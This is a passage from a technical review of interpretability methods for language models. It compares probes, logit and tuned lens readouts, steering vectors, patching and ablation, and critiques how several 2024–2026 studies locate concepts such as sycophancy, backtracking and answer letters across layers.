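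The location of the steepest rise also depends on scale, because the probe score grows with the norm of the residual stream. *Intrinsic Structure* measured 7.7% growth per layer in Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, a score of 10 at layer 1 would reach 59 at layer 25. The score would rise by 0.8 at layer 2 and by 4.2 at layer 25, so the belief layer would be the last one. Dividing the score by the average norm at each layer would correct for this. The measure also uses only texts that have the concept. If the scores of the other texts rise equally fast, the belief layer marks a shift that affects both groups.

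Smoothing can also move the belief layer. Suppose a score jumps by 6 at layer 10 and later rises by 4 at each of layers 14 to 17. The steepest single step is at layer 10. Averaging over three layers, as Henry does, reduces the jump to a slope of 2 but leaves the later rise with a slope of 4, so the belief layer moves from 10 to 15 or 16.

A steep rise in the score may also come from information copied from other tokens. Palit and colleagues measure the score at the last token, but the toxic word may come much earlier. Attention can copy information about that word to the last token at a late layer, long after the model has detected it. Their findings on toxicity fit this explanation. Two first-layer features that respond to slurs and expletives already predict much of the probe's confidence, and probes detect toxicity well from early layers on, even though the belief layer is 22. Measuring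 the score at the toxic word as well as at the last token would help to distinguish the layer where the model detects toxicity from the layer where attention copies that information to the last token.

The accuracy requirement did not prevent a poor choice in Llama-3.2-1B, where the belief layer for truthfulness was layer 1, with an accuracy of 55.2%. Accuracy varied little across layers, so even a layer near chance was close to the peak. With about 2,000 test texts, 55.2% is more than four standard errors above chance, so a shuffled-label baseline would not have rejected it either. Removing the eleven or so features that fed only the probe left its score unchanged at 0.11.

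### Matching controls to rival explanations

| Rival explanation for a peak | Control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises words, topics or positions | Random labels that follow the word, topic or position | Activations may really contain the information behind the random labels |
| The probe needs many examples or a complicated rule | Description length | Which information the probe uses |
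| Word embeddings and random mixing are enough | The same probe on an untrained network | Whether the model uses what training added |
| Hard and easy examples differ | Differences within the same question | Other differences between the matched examples, such as wording |
| Chance produced the score at one layer | Shuffled labels | Confounds that go along with the real labels |
| The best of many layers is high by chance | Shuffled maxima, or separate data for choosing the layer | Whether neighbouring layers are really worse |
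| Earlier layers wrote the information | Steepest rise, corrected for scale | Whether it came from another token |
| The model does not use the information | Ablation | Which layer matters, if the ablation covers all of them |

A positive control tests whether a low score comes from a broken procedure. If a probe has perfect accuracy at every layer, none of these controls can produce a meaningful peak, because accuracy does not distinguish the layers.

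The table omits output proximity because a real difference in upcoming words can remain under all of these controls. In the capitulation study, the activations come from the token just before the model's reply. A model about to give in may well open with different words from one about to stand firm, and the direction could partly encode those words.

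## Tests that read the vectors as next-token predictions

The capitulation direction may partly encode the opening words of the model's reply. Researchers can check for this by passing an activation, or the concept vector itself, through the unembedding and seeing which tokens score highest. This vocabulary readout can help tell whether a late peak marks a concept or only a choice between upcoming words, but it can miss a lot in the early layers.

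### How the vocabulary readout works

The readout treats layer $\ell$ as if it were the last one and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at that point:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell)\right)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 as the logit lens. It involves no training, so it cannot memorise labels as a probe can. At the last layer it gives the model's own prediction. At earlier layers it works only if the information already lies in directions that the unembedding uses. Suppose layer 10 encodes that a question is about the capital of France along a direction orthogonal to the unembedding rows of all city names, and layer 20 uses this information to write "Paris" into the residual stream. The readout at layer 10 would show no trace of Paris, although the stream already contains the information that layer 20 uses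 to produce the answer.

The readout can also be consistently biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it gives some tokens more probability than the model's final prediction does, and that this bias lasts until the very end of the network. At early layers, the results can be close to arbitrary. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), most of the top-ranked tokens at these layers were outside the thousand most frequent, as would be most tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

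The tuned lens tries to fix this by training a small correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\right)$$

Researchers fit the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This improves the predictions, but a tuned lens, like a probe, can learn to infer things the model has not yet computed. For example, it can learn from the word embeddings alone that "York" often follows "New", so a sensible prediction at layer 1 may come from the lens rather than the model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* checked whether its tuned lens merely favoured frequent words at early layers and concluded that it did not. This rules out a constant bias, but the lens could still be making its own inferences.

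The tuned lens is not always better than the plain readout. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both to image tokens in four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. Compared with the plain readout, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable tokens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and lowered it in the other three. In one of those three, it raised the share at early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31.

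The plain readout is more dependable for a vector that a researcher adds to the stream. The added vector stays in the running sum, so $W_U v$ gives its direct effect on the token scores whether it is added at layer 2 or layer 30, apart from the final rescaling and any later layer that cancels it. The calculation leaves out how later layers respond to the vector, which may be nearly the whole effect when it is added at an early layer.

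### Readout accuracy as a predictor of steering

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether the readout predicts at which layers and for which concepts steering works. The main model was Gemma-2-2B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 25. Billa wrote five families of prompts with single-token answers and measured readout accuracy, the share of prompts for which the correct answer scores highest among about 256,000 tokens. For comparison, Billa also trained a nonlinear probe at each layer. The probe is a small network that adjusts the activation before it goes through the same unembedding.

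| Family | Example | Peak readout accuracy | Readout exceeds 10% from | Best probe accuracy | Probe exceeds 50% from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," | 71.1% (layer 24) | Layer 19 | 95.4% | Layer 1 |
| Arithmetic | "2 + 5 =" | 68.6% (layer 23) | Layer 21 | 90.4% | Layer 11 |
| Word change | "The opposite of hot is" | 51.2% (layer 24) | Layer 18 | 64.7% | Layer 19 |
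| Analogy | "hot is to cold as big is to" | 45.1% (layer 24) | Layer 17 | 62.9% | Layer 20 |
| Geography | "Paris is the capital of" | 28.0% (layer 25) | Layer 22 | 100% | Layer 7 |

Readout accuracy was zero for all five families through layer 15 and rose steeply between about layers 18 and 24, but the probe already scored 91% on sequences at layer 5. Billa interprets this gap to mean that the model represents some answers early, in a form the unembedding cannot yet decode. Billa also sees a similar late emergence in emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

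The early probe scores may have a simpler explanation. Once attention has copied "Wednesday" to the last position, a probe can learn from its training prompts that the answer is "Thursday", whether or not the model has worked this out. Assigning a random answer to each final word, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task, would test this. Nadaf's *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how much a control can matter. When the task was to name an object's colour, probes on six models had the right colour among their top ten tokens 82% to 88% of the time, but they did at least as well when trained on shuffled colours, because there are so few colours to choose from.

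For the steering test, Billa picked one target answer per family, such as "9" for arithmetic. The vector at each layer was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the others. Billa then added it to the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation $\rho$ between readout accuracy and this rise was between 0.72 and 0.87 within each family. Linear probes exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer, so they were little help in choosing one. Steering at the layer where the sequence probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

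Readout accuracy and steering success both increase with depth, which could by itself produce a correlation between them. Over all 130 combinations of family and layer, their rank correlation $\rho$ was 0.777. Controlling for layer number gave a partial Pearson correlation of 0.507, though some of this drop may come from the change of measure. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

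Controlling for layer number also corrects too little for curves of this shape, because it removes only a linear trend. Suppose one score is 0 through layer 17 and 1 from layer 18 on, while another is 0 through layer 17 and then rises by 1 at every layer. Their partial correlation is 0.62, although they may have nothing in common except that both start rising after layer 17.

Billa's strongest result compares concepts instead of layers. It uses pairs of single-token answers, such as Europe/Asia or metal/wood, with similar templates and balanced groups. Across 23 or 24 such pairs in each of five models, a concept's peak readout accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect, with $\rho$ between 0.86 and 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with peak readout accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B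 and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the two Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Why steering can succeed late

According to Billa, the correlation arises because steering with a vector raises a token's probability if the vector gives that token a high score when passed through the unembedding. For example, readout accuracy for even/odd in Gemma-2-2B peaked at 26.5%, but steering raised the target word's probability by less than 0.01. The even/odd vector ranked the target word below 13,000th place when passed through the unembedding.

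This explanation also limits what the study can show about location. Because the groups differ in their next token, the algebra of the output layer requires their mean difference to favour that token. Adding this vector just before the output will raise the token's probability, which is also the steering score, even if that layer did nothing to work out the arithmetic or geography answer. Success in late layers on single-token answers can therefore result from those layers being close to the output. Readout accuracy measures how close the answer is to being complete in the form the output layer needs.

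The difference between the two lenses fits this account. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer with the highest plain readout accuracy was the best or nearly the best steering layer for four of the five families. The tuned lens identified the best layer only for geography. The tuned lens corrects for differences between a layer and the output, but a steering vector that stays in the residual stream gets no such correction.

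Steering strength is another problem, because Billa added each layer's mean difference at its original length, without rescaling it to a fixed length or a fixed share of the residual stream's length. A vector that does nothing at layer 13 may be too short there. Across concepts, longer vectors disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts much more (rank correlation 0.96). The Europe/Asia vector had a length of 112.5, compared with 13.9 for even/odd and 2.4 for natural/artificial, so some of the concepts that failed to steer may have had vectors that were too short. Testing several strengths at every layer would show whether the advantage of later layers remains.

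### Task vectors that work early

Nadaf did vary the strength, from 0.5 to 5 times the original vector, and found the opposite pattern for a different kind of vector, called a function vector. Each function vector is the mean activation on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task minus the mean on prompts without examples. The 12 tasks included naming a country's capital and forming a past tense. Across six models, the vectors generally steered best at early layers, often layers 2 to 8, while correct answers typically became readable around layers 28 to 32.

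The capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B showed one of the largest gaps between steering and readout. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but without steering, the correct token was among the readout's top ten for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. A tuned lens closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. A nonlinear probe with a shuffled control closed 5 of the 10 that Nadaf tested.

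The contrast sets explain much of the disagreement with Billa. A vector for "9" contrasts one answer with others, so it can act directly on the output. But a vector for "name the capital" averages over many countries, so it cannot favour Paris over Rome. It has to enter the stream early enough for later layers to combine it with the country in the prompt.

The size of Nadaf's gaps is less certain because the two scores use different criteria. Steering succeeds if the answer appears within about five generated tokens, while the readout score counts only the answer's first token at the next position. A reply of "the city of Paris" would therefore count as successful steering but could fail the readout test. Even after successful steering, the readout score for capitals in Llama stayed below 8% at every layer. The readout at the last layer is the model's own prediction, so the different criteria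 probably explain part of this gap.

### A backtracking vector that does not spell "wait"

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution and try another approach, typically with a sentence that begins "Wait". A vector meant to represent this backtracking could easily represent the word "Wait" instead. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model trained from Llama-3.1-8B.

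Ward and colleagues collected the reasoning model's solutions to 300 problems and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtrack. They then took activations from a window about 13 to 8 tokens before each backtracking event, which usually covers the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted the mean over all sentences. Vectors from this window worked better than vectors from the event itself. Running the same texts through the original Llama model gave a very similar vector, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The original model's vector also caused backtracking when they added it to the reasoning model, but not when they added it to the original model.

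To see whether the vector favours backtracking words directly, they averaged its unembedding scores over the set $\mathcal{B}$ of all tokens containing "wait" or "but":

$$s(v) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{B}} w_t\cdot v$$

where $w_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$. The layer-10 vector from the original model had no substantial positive score, yet layer 10 was about the best of the 32 layers for steering. Vectors from later layers did score high on these words and were less effective.

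The score measures the added vector's direct effect on the output, so the usual doubts about early readouts matter little here. At layer 10 that effect is too small to explain the steering, so later layers must turn the vector into backtracking. The late scores are harder to compare with one another because the formula does not divide by the length of $v$. A longer vector scores higher even if it is no better aligned with "wait". Dividing by the length, or subtracting the average score of randomly chosen tokens, would help.

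Ward and colleagues measured the effect of steering on backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged by these keywords were backtracking without steering, but only 48% at strength 12, the highest tested. Strong steering may therefore produce some "wait"s without a change of approach. In a manual check, Ward and colleagues judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking, a higher share than GPT-4o did, partly because GPT-4o had put some of them in other categories.

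### When a vector stands in for a word

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors, one layer at a time, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a single vector at the last of the 28 layers closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and one with all its weights trained. This vector worked mostly by changing the first word of the answer.

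This vector was closest to the unembedding row for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. The vector was present at every position, but its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first token of the answer. Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and put "To" at the start of the answer instead. This raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", though the effect was weaker.

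The vector one layer earlier improved accuracy more than the last-layer vector did, but routing it around the final block removed this advantage. The feed-forward network in that block produced much of the extra gain. These are trained vectors, but a mean-difference vector added after the last layer can also only change token scores, because just the normalisation and the unembedding remain. Replacing the vector with the word it promotes most is a simple test that researchers could use for other late vectors too.

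Very strong steering has a similar result at any layer. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that as the strength $\alpha$ of an added vector grows, the token scores $y$ approach the readout of the vector itself:

$$y(\alpha) \to W_U\,\text{LN}(v)$$

Each later layer takes a normalised copy of the stream as input, so its output stays bounded as $\alpha v$ grows with $\alpha$. Eventually the vector outweighs both the prompt and the later layers' outputs. At a strength of 200, vectors for joy made tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter" most likely. Comparing layers at extreme strengths therefore mostly compares vocabulary readouts. At the final layer, the dominant tokens were generally those with the most extreme log-odds between the two groups, as the algebra predicts. This was not generally true at intermediate layers.

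### Vectors for "A" and "B"

Multiple-choice questions make the next-token problem worse, because a concept and a letter can coincide throughout the contrast set. Researchers often append the answer letter to each question and record the activation there. If the answer showing the concept is "A" in 60% of questions and "B" in 40%, and the other answer has the remaining letters, the mean difference contains

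$$(0.6\,a+0.4\,b)-(0.4\,a+0.6\,b)=0.2\,(a-b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the parts of the activation that depend on the letters. An even split cancels this term. Recording the activation just before the answer avoids the letter as input, but the model is then about to produce it.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors represent an answer's letter or its meaning, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their questions asked whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a situation. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They built the vectors at about 75% of each model's depth, from prompts where A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters and kept the same vectors. When A means expected and C means normal, a vector from taboo to expected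 should favour A if it represents the meaning and C if it represents the letter.

The table gives the change in the log-odds between the two relevant answers, averaged over models and pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
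| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering looked very successful, since an effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100. When the letters changed, most of that effect stayed with the letters. The models answered only about half the questions correctly without steering, but most of the effect still stayed with the letters on pairs that a model got right under all six assignments.

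Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the answers and replaced A/B/C with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. In every model, the vectors followed the identifier more than its place in the list. New identifiers weakened the effect. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. In this larger set of conditions, Qwen2.5-7B followed meaning more than identifiers, unlike the other three models.

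The results also depended on depth. Gao and colleagues repeated the letter swaps at four depths, rescaling each vector to its length at 75% depth, and measured how much the swaps changed the difference between two answer probabilities.

| Depth | Shift towards the original letter | Letter shift minus meaning shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | −0.061 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.236 |
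| 87.5% | 0.160 | 0.208 |

Halfway through the models, the vectors followed meaning more than letters, but in the later layers they followed letters more. Differences in vector length cannot explain this change. If the residual stream grows with depth, vectors of equal length are smaller relative to the stream in later layers. The change is good evidence that the same contrast set can produce a vector that represents a concept at one layer and mainly an upcoming token at another.

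The vectors followed meaning more than letters under all five reassignments on one dataset, which contains actions that people judge bad, OK or good. Depth may also help explain this exception, because Gao and colleagues used layers near the middle for this dataset in three of the four models. But they also used a different strength and less closely matched pairs, so the comparison doesn't establish whether depth made the difference.

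### Removing the upcoming answer

Another way to keep the answer letters out of the vector is to record activations before the answer options appear. When Gao and colleagues took the vector at the end of the scenario, its letter effect fell by 98.3%, from 0.218 to 0.004. Its effect on meaning also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, and rescaling it to the length of the vector taken just before the answer restored neither effect. The early vector was therefore free of letters but hardly steered the model. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) likewise found that the most effective vectors come from positions where the model is about to produce or continue the target behaviour. Its remedy, tail subtraction, removes what these positions share because of the prompt and the continuation.

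A researcher can also remove the part of a vector that affects the answer tokens. At 75% depth, later layers still process the vector, so the unembedding rows of A, B and C are not enough. Gao and colleagues instead calculated in which directions a small change in the stream would most alter the score differences between the letters. They collected these directions in a matrix $U$ with 4 to 16 columns at right angles to each other and split the vector into two parts:

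$$v = UU^\top v + (I-UU^\top)\,v$$

The part of the vector inside the answer directions had 15.4% of its squared length and kept 96.3% of its letter effect. The remainder, with the other 84.6%, kept 1.0%. The remainder's effect on meaning was only about a third of the full vector's, which was already small, so removing the answer directions did not reveal a vector for meaning.

At that layer, the part of the vector responsible for almost all of the steering effect on the answer letters makes up only 15.4% of the squared length, so removing it lowers the raw norm by only 8%. A raw-norm peak therefore need not come from the answer letters, even if a steering peak at the same layer comes almost entirely from them. Computing the raw norm and the steering effect for this part and the remainder at every layer would show which of the two peaks depends on the upcoming answer.

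Free-form answers provide a check that doesn't depend on answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models and had language models rate the replies from 0 to 10. A refusal vector that strongly shifted the choice between A and B did not increase refusals in free text, where the average rating changed by −0.13. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed to increase the sycophantic choice between A and B but raised the rating of free replies by 1.11 points.

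## Experiments that change activations at chosen layers

A vocabulary readout leaves out what later layers do with a vector. To measure that, researchers change the activations at one layer and record how the model's output changes. Repeating this at many layers gives an effect curve, which they can compare with the separation curve for the same concept. The two curves often peak at different layers, partly because interventions introduce their own distortions.

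### What a change at one layer tests

In patching, a researcher runs the model on two texts and copies the activation at one layer and token position from the first run into the second. If the second run's output becomes more like the first's, the copied activation contains information that the rest of the model uses. Patching replaces the whole activation, so it cannot isolate the effect of the concept's direction.

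Ablation removes one direction. With $u$ a vector of length 1, the researcher changes the activation to

$$h \leftarrow h-\alpha\,(h\cdot u)\,u$$

where $\alpha=1$ removes the whole component along $u$. If the output changes, the model relied on that component. Steering adds the direction instead, $h \leftarrow h+\beta u$. It tests whether later layers respond to the direction, which they may do even if the model's own activations contain nothing along it at that layer.

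Suppose a 20-layer model completes "The film was dreadful. My verdict:" with "bad". Layer 4 adds the sentiment to the residual stream at "dreadful", attention in layer 12 copies it to the last token, and layer 16 uses it there to raise the score of "bad". For each change to the activations, the table lists the layers after which making that change would alter the verdict, counting the token vectors as layer 0. The patched activations come from the same text with "wonderful" in place of "dreadful", and the steering is strong enough to outweigh the original sentiment.

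| Change | At "dreadful" | At the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the whole activation | 0–11 | 12–20 |
| Ablating the sentiment direction | 4–11 | 12–15 |
| Steering along the sentiment direction | 0–11 | 0–15 |

The edges of these windows mark the layers that write, copy or use the sentiment. Ablation at "dreadful" stops working after layer 11 because layer 12 has already copied the information, although the sentiment is still readable there. Steering works even at the earliest layers because an added vector stays in the residual stream until some layer reads it, so it can succeed at layer 2 even if the model doesn't represent sentiment there.

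Near the output, a direction may work only because it matches the unembedding rows of particular words. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) wanted a higher-level feature, so they excluded the last fifth of layers when choosing a direction. This cut-off is a rule of thumb. When Gao and colleagues reassigned the answer letters, the vectors already followed letters more than meaning at 62.5% depth, which is before the cut-off.

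### Separation first, effect later

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) measured separation and ablation effects at the same layers. They studied sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B-it using 948 situations in which someone feels social pressure to agree. The model responded to each situation as four characters: a neutral person, one who agrees out of warmth, one who flatters to win approval, and one who gives in to avoid conflict. At the last prompt token, they subtracted the neutral character's activation from each of the other three, which cancels what the four prompts share.

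For each sycophantic character, they found the 32 directions along which these differences varied most and removed them at one layer. They measured the change in the next-token probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The score is

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{KL}_{\text{ablated}}-\text{KL}_{\text{random}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{zeroed}}-\text{KL}_{\text{random}}}$$

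where $\text{KL}_{\text{random}}$ comes from removing 32 random directions and $\text{KL}_{\text{zeroed}}$ from setting the layer's whole output to zero. The separation column gives the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group and has a maximum of 1.

| Layer | Separation | Necessity, warmth | Necessity, flattery | Necessity, conflict avoidance |
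|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.138 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 18 | 0.365 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 | 0.0025 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 0.0632 | 0.0079 | 0.0119 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 0.0335 | 0.0110 | 0.0438 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.0080 | 0.0054 | 0.0061 |
| 34 | 0.140 | 0.0079 | 0.0042 | 0.0034 |

Separation peaks at layer 18, where ablation has almost no effect. The effect of ablation peaks at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for the other two. Probes had perfect accuracy from layer 14 on, so their accuracy had no single peak. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents the kind of sycophancy first and acts on it four to eight layers later.

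They sampled only every fourth layer, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If each curve has a single peak, separation peaks between layers 15 and 21 and the warmth effect between layers 19 and 25, so both could peak at layer 20. The conflict avoidance effect would still peak later than separation, between layers 23 and 29.

The effects are also very small, the largest being only 6% of the effect of zeroing the layer. The choice of outcome measure may be partly responsible. In the vocabulary readout at layer 40, near the end of the model, each sycophantic character's next-token distribution differed from the neutral character's by a KL divergence of only 0.05 to 0.11. The characters evidently began their replies in much the same way, so ablation had little to undo. The full replies did differ, and a judge model gave the sycophantic characters average sycophancy scores of 0.87 to 0.94, compared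 with 0.35 for the neutral one. Measuring the effect on whole replies would be a fairer test.

The same readout shows a much larger divergence at layer 33, reaching 18.6 for warmth. The last layers remove nearly all of this difference, so layer 33 cannot be where the model selects different first words. This contradicts Jain and colleagues' interpretation of layer 33 as the stage at which the model commits to an output.

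Adding directions at layer 18 gave a very different result from removing them. When Jain and colleagues added the flattery difference, restricted to its eight main directions, to runs with the neutral character, they recovered 98% of the shift that the flattering character produces. For warmth, the average was 86%, but the standard deviation was 230 percentage points, so only the flattery result is reliable.

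The contrast probably arises because the character description stays in the prompt. If a researcher removes flattery from the last token at layer 18, attention in later layers can copy it again from the description. A neutral prompt contains no such description, so the injected vector is the only source of flattery. A weak ablation effect at one layer therefore doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the concept there.

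### Perfect probes and one direction

Probe accuracy can be equally high in two models when ablation works in only one of them. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on images use image-related representations to solve spatial problems in plain text. For each model, they subtracted the mean representation of images from that of text and ablated the resulting direction while the model answered text questions. The spatial task was to follow a list of movements and say whether they lead back to the start, and the control task was to evaluate logical expressions. Their selectivity score is the change in accuracy on the control task minus the change on the spatial task, so a positive score means that accuracy fell more on the spatial task.

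In Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, ablating a direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on the spatial task by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the control by 5.6, a selectivity of +33.2. Ablation also lowered spatial accuracy by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, but by no more than 6 at layers 0 to 4. A probe trained to distinguish the two tasks' prompts scored 1.000 at every layer, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to vocabulary, since one task uses words like "left" and the other words like "True". A probe limited to the ablated direction also scored 1.000 at layer 5, but it still averaged 0.982 over layers 7 to 15, so its scores would have indicated a much wider range of layers than the ablation did.

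BAGEL, a model from ByteDance, uses one image encoding for understanding and another for generation. The full probe again scored at least 0.999 at every layer. Ablating the direction from the understanding path at layers 21 to 27 gave a selectivity of −7.3 points, which is not significantly different from zero, although a probe on that direction alone reached 0.73. Ablating the direction from the generation path at the same layers gave +16.8 points, so the failure is specific to the understanding-path direction.

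Weak ablation is unlikely to explain the failure. Zhang and colleagues removed 30% of the component at each of the seven layers. If the direction stayed the same across layers and no layer added the component back, only $0.7^7$, or 8%, of it would remain. Removing 50% per layer gave −10.9 points, which was not significant either. Their explanation is that this direction is almost the same as the one along which activations vary most, so removing it damages many abilities at once.

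The Chameleon result also needs some caution, because the drop in accuracy after ablation, from 42.0% to 14.4%, may come partly from a failure to give a valid answer. The spatial questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that had lost track of the movements but still answered "yes" or "no" would score about 50%. The model scored below that even before ablation. The control doesn't rule out invalid answers to the spatial questions, because its own answers are "True" and "False".

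Strengthening the direction also lowered accuracy on the spatial task, by 15.3 points when Zhang and colleagues increased the component by 30% at layers 0 to 7. The control barely changed. Removing the component completely at the same layers lowered spatial accuracy by 22.0 points. The spatial task is sensitive to changes along this direction either way, which is weaker evidence than if removal had lowered accuracy and strengthening had raised it.

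### Edits that work earlier than the readout

In the sycophancy study the effect came after the separation peak, but it can also come before the layer where researchers read the concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* steered Llama 3.1 8B from one category to another. In "Paris is part of", for instance, the edit subtracts a vector for being part of France at the token "Paris" and adds one for being part of Germany:

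$$h \leftarrow h+\beta\,\lVert h\rVert\,(v_{\text{Germany}}-v_{\text{France}})$$

The edit succeeds if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France". The vectors describe activations at layer 12, but they worked best at earlier layers.

| Edited layers | Share of successful edits |
|---|---|
| All | 0.56 |
| 1–10 | 0.40 |
| 12–21 | 0.04 |
| 21–30 | 0.002 |

Each edit is proportional to the activation's length, and each of the three ranges contains ten layers, so neither norm growth nor the number of edited layers can explain the decline. The study suggests that the relevant information has already moved to other positions by the time of the later edits. In the first column of the invented example, changes at "dreadful" likewise stop working once attention has copied the sentiment elsewhere. The low success rate at layers 12 to 21 is therefore not evidence that the category has disappeared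 from "Paris".

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found a smaller gap in the same direction. They compared names that a model reads as one token, such as "Emily", with similar names that it splits, such as "Emilee". For concepts such as competence, they computed a direction from adjectives with opposite meanings. They then measured how strongly a name's activation favours these adjectives at a readout layer chosen for each model.

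The experiment tested the direction by shifting the activations of one name in a pair along it and those of the other against it, then reversing the two shifts and comparing the probabilities of a later two-way choice. At the readout layer, the difference in probability was 0.153 for Qwen3-4B, 0.155 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.094 for Ministral-3-3B. In the first two models, the direction had a larger effect than every control, including a direction for an unrelated concept. In Ministral, it had a larger effect than every control slightly earlier, at layer 8, where the difference was 0.142.

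An edit at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which may be enough to explain Ministral's larger effect. Token position probably explains much of the contrast with the sycophancy study. Edits to "Paris" or to a name have to come before attention copies the information to later tokens. Jain and colleagues ablated directions at the last token, where information can arrive late and still affect the answer. Comparing a separation peak with an effect peak makes sense only if both are measured at the same token.

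### Repair by later layers

Later layers can weaken the effect of an edit by restoring information it removed or cancelling information it added. The hierarchy results weakly suggest this. Edits at layers 12 to 30 did almost nothing by themselves, but editing all layers succeeded 16 percentage points more often than editing only layers 1 to 10. Repeated edits may stop later layers from undoing the early ones, although the edits at layers 0, 11 and 31 could also have contributed to the difference.

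Ablating a direction at every layer, as Aamir and Bin Adil did for capitulation, prevents much of this repair but can't show which layer matters. Ablating more layers can also do less damage. In Qwen3-VL-8B, an image-and-text model from Alibaba, Zhang and colleagues found that ablating the direction at layer 8 alone lowered accuracy on questions about coloured objects by 75.7 points. Ablating the direction at each of layers 0 to 8 lowered it by only 28.7 points.

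Poorly estimated vectors may explain why ablating the directions at layers 0 to 8 had only a moderate effect. Zhang and colleagues computed these directions from images of random pixels, and in the first few layers they differed considerably from directions computed from photographs. Ablating the photograph-based directions at layers 0 to 8 reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 3.3%. How important a block of layers appears can therefore depend on the images used to compute the vectors.

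In Chameleon-30B, using a poor vector hid the effect completely. Ablating a direction computed from the token embeddings or from made-up image tokens had no selective effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Ablating a direction computed from real images passed through the model gave a selectivity of +33.2 points at layers 12 to 23 and +22.4 at layers 36 to 47, but none at layers 24 to 35. An effect can therefore peak in two separate ranges of layers, and reporting only the highest peak would miss one of them.

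Researchers sometimes infer repair from the effects of removing pairs of attention heads. In the sycophancy study, removing heads 3 and 9 of layer 22 together gave a KL divergence of 0.032, more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.018. Jain and colleagues describe these heads as cooperating. They describe heads 10 and 11, which had a joint effect of 0.004 and a sum of 0.019, as compensating for each other.

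Both results could occur even if the heads don't interact and their changes to the output simply add. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two heads shift the output equally far, the ratio of their joint effect to the sum of their separate effects would therefore be about 2 when the shifts are in the same direction and 0 when they are in opposite directions. The measured ratios of 1.7 and 0.2 lie between these extremes. If each head compensated for the loss of the other, removing either one would have little effect and removing both would have a large effect, so the ratio would be well above 2.

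### Equal strength and random directions

A larger effect at one layer may just mean that the change there was larger. This can happen with unscaled vectors, such as those in Billa's steering test. Scaling each change to the activation's length, as in the hierarchy study, corrects for activations growing with depth, but the best strength can still differ between layers.

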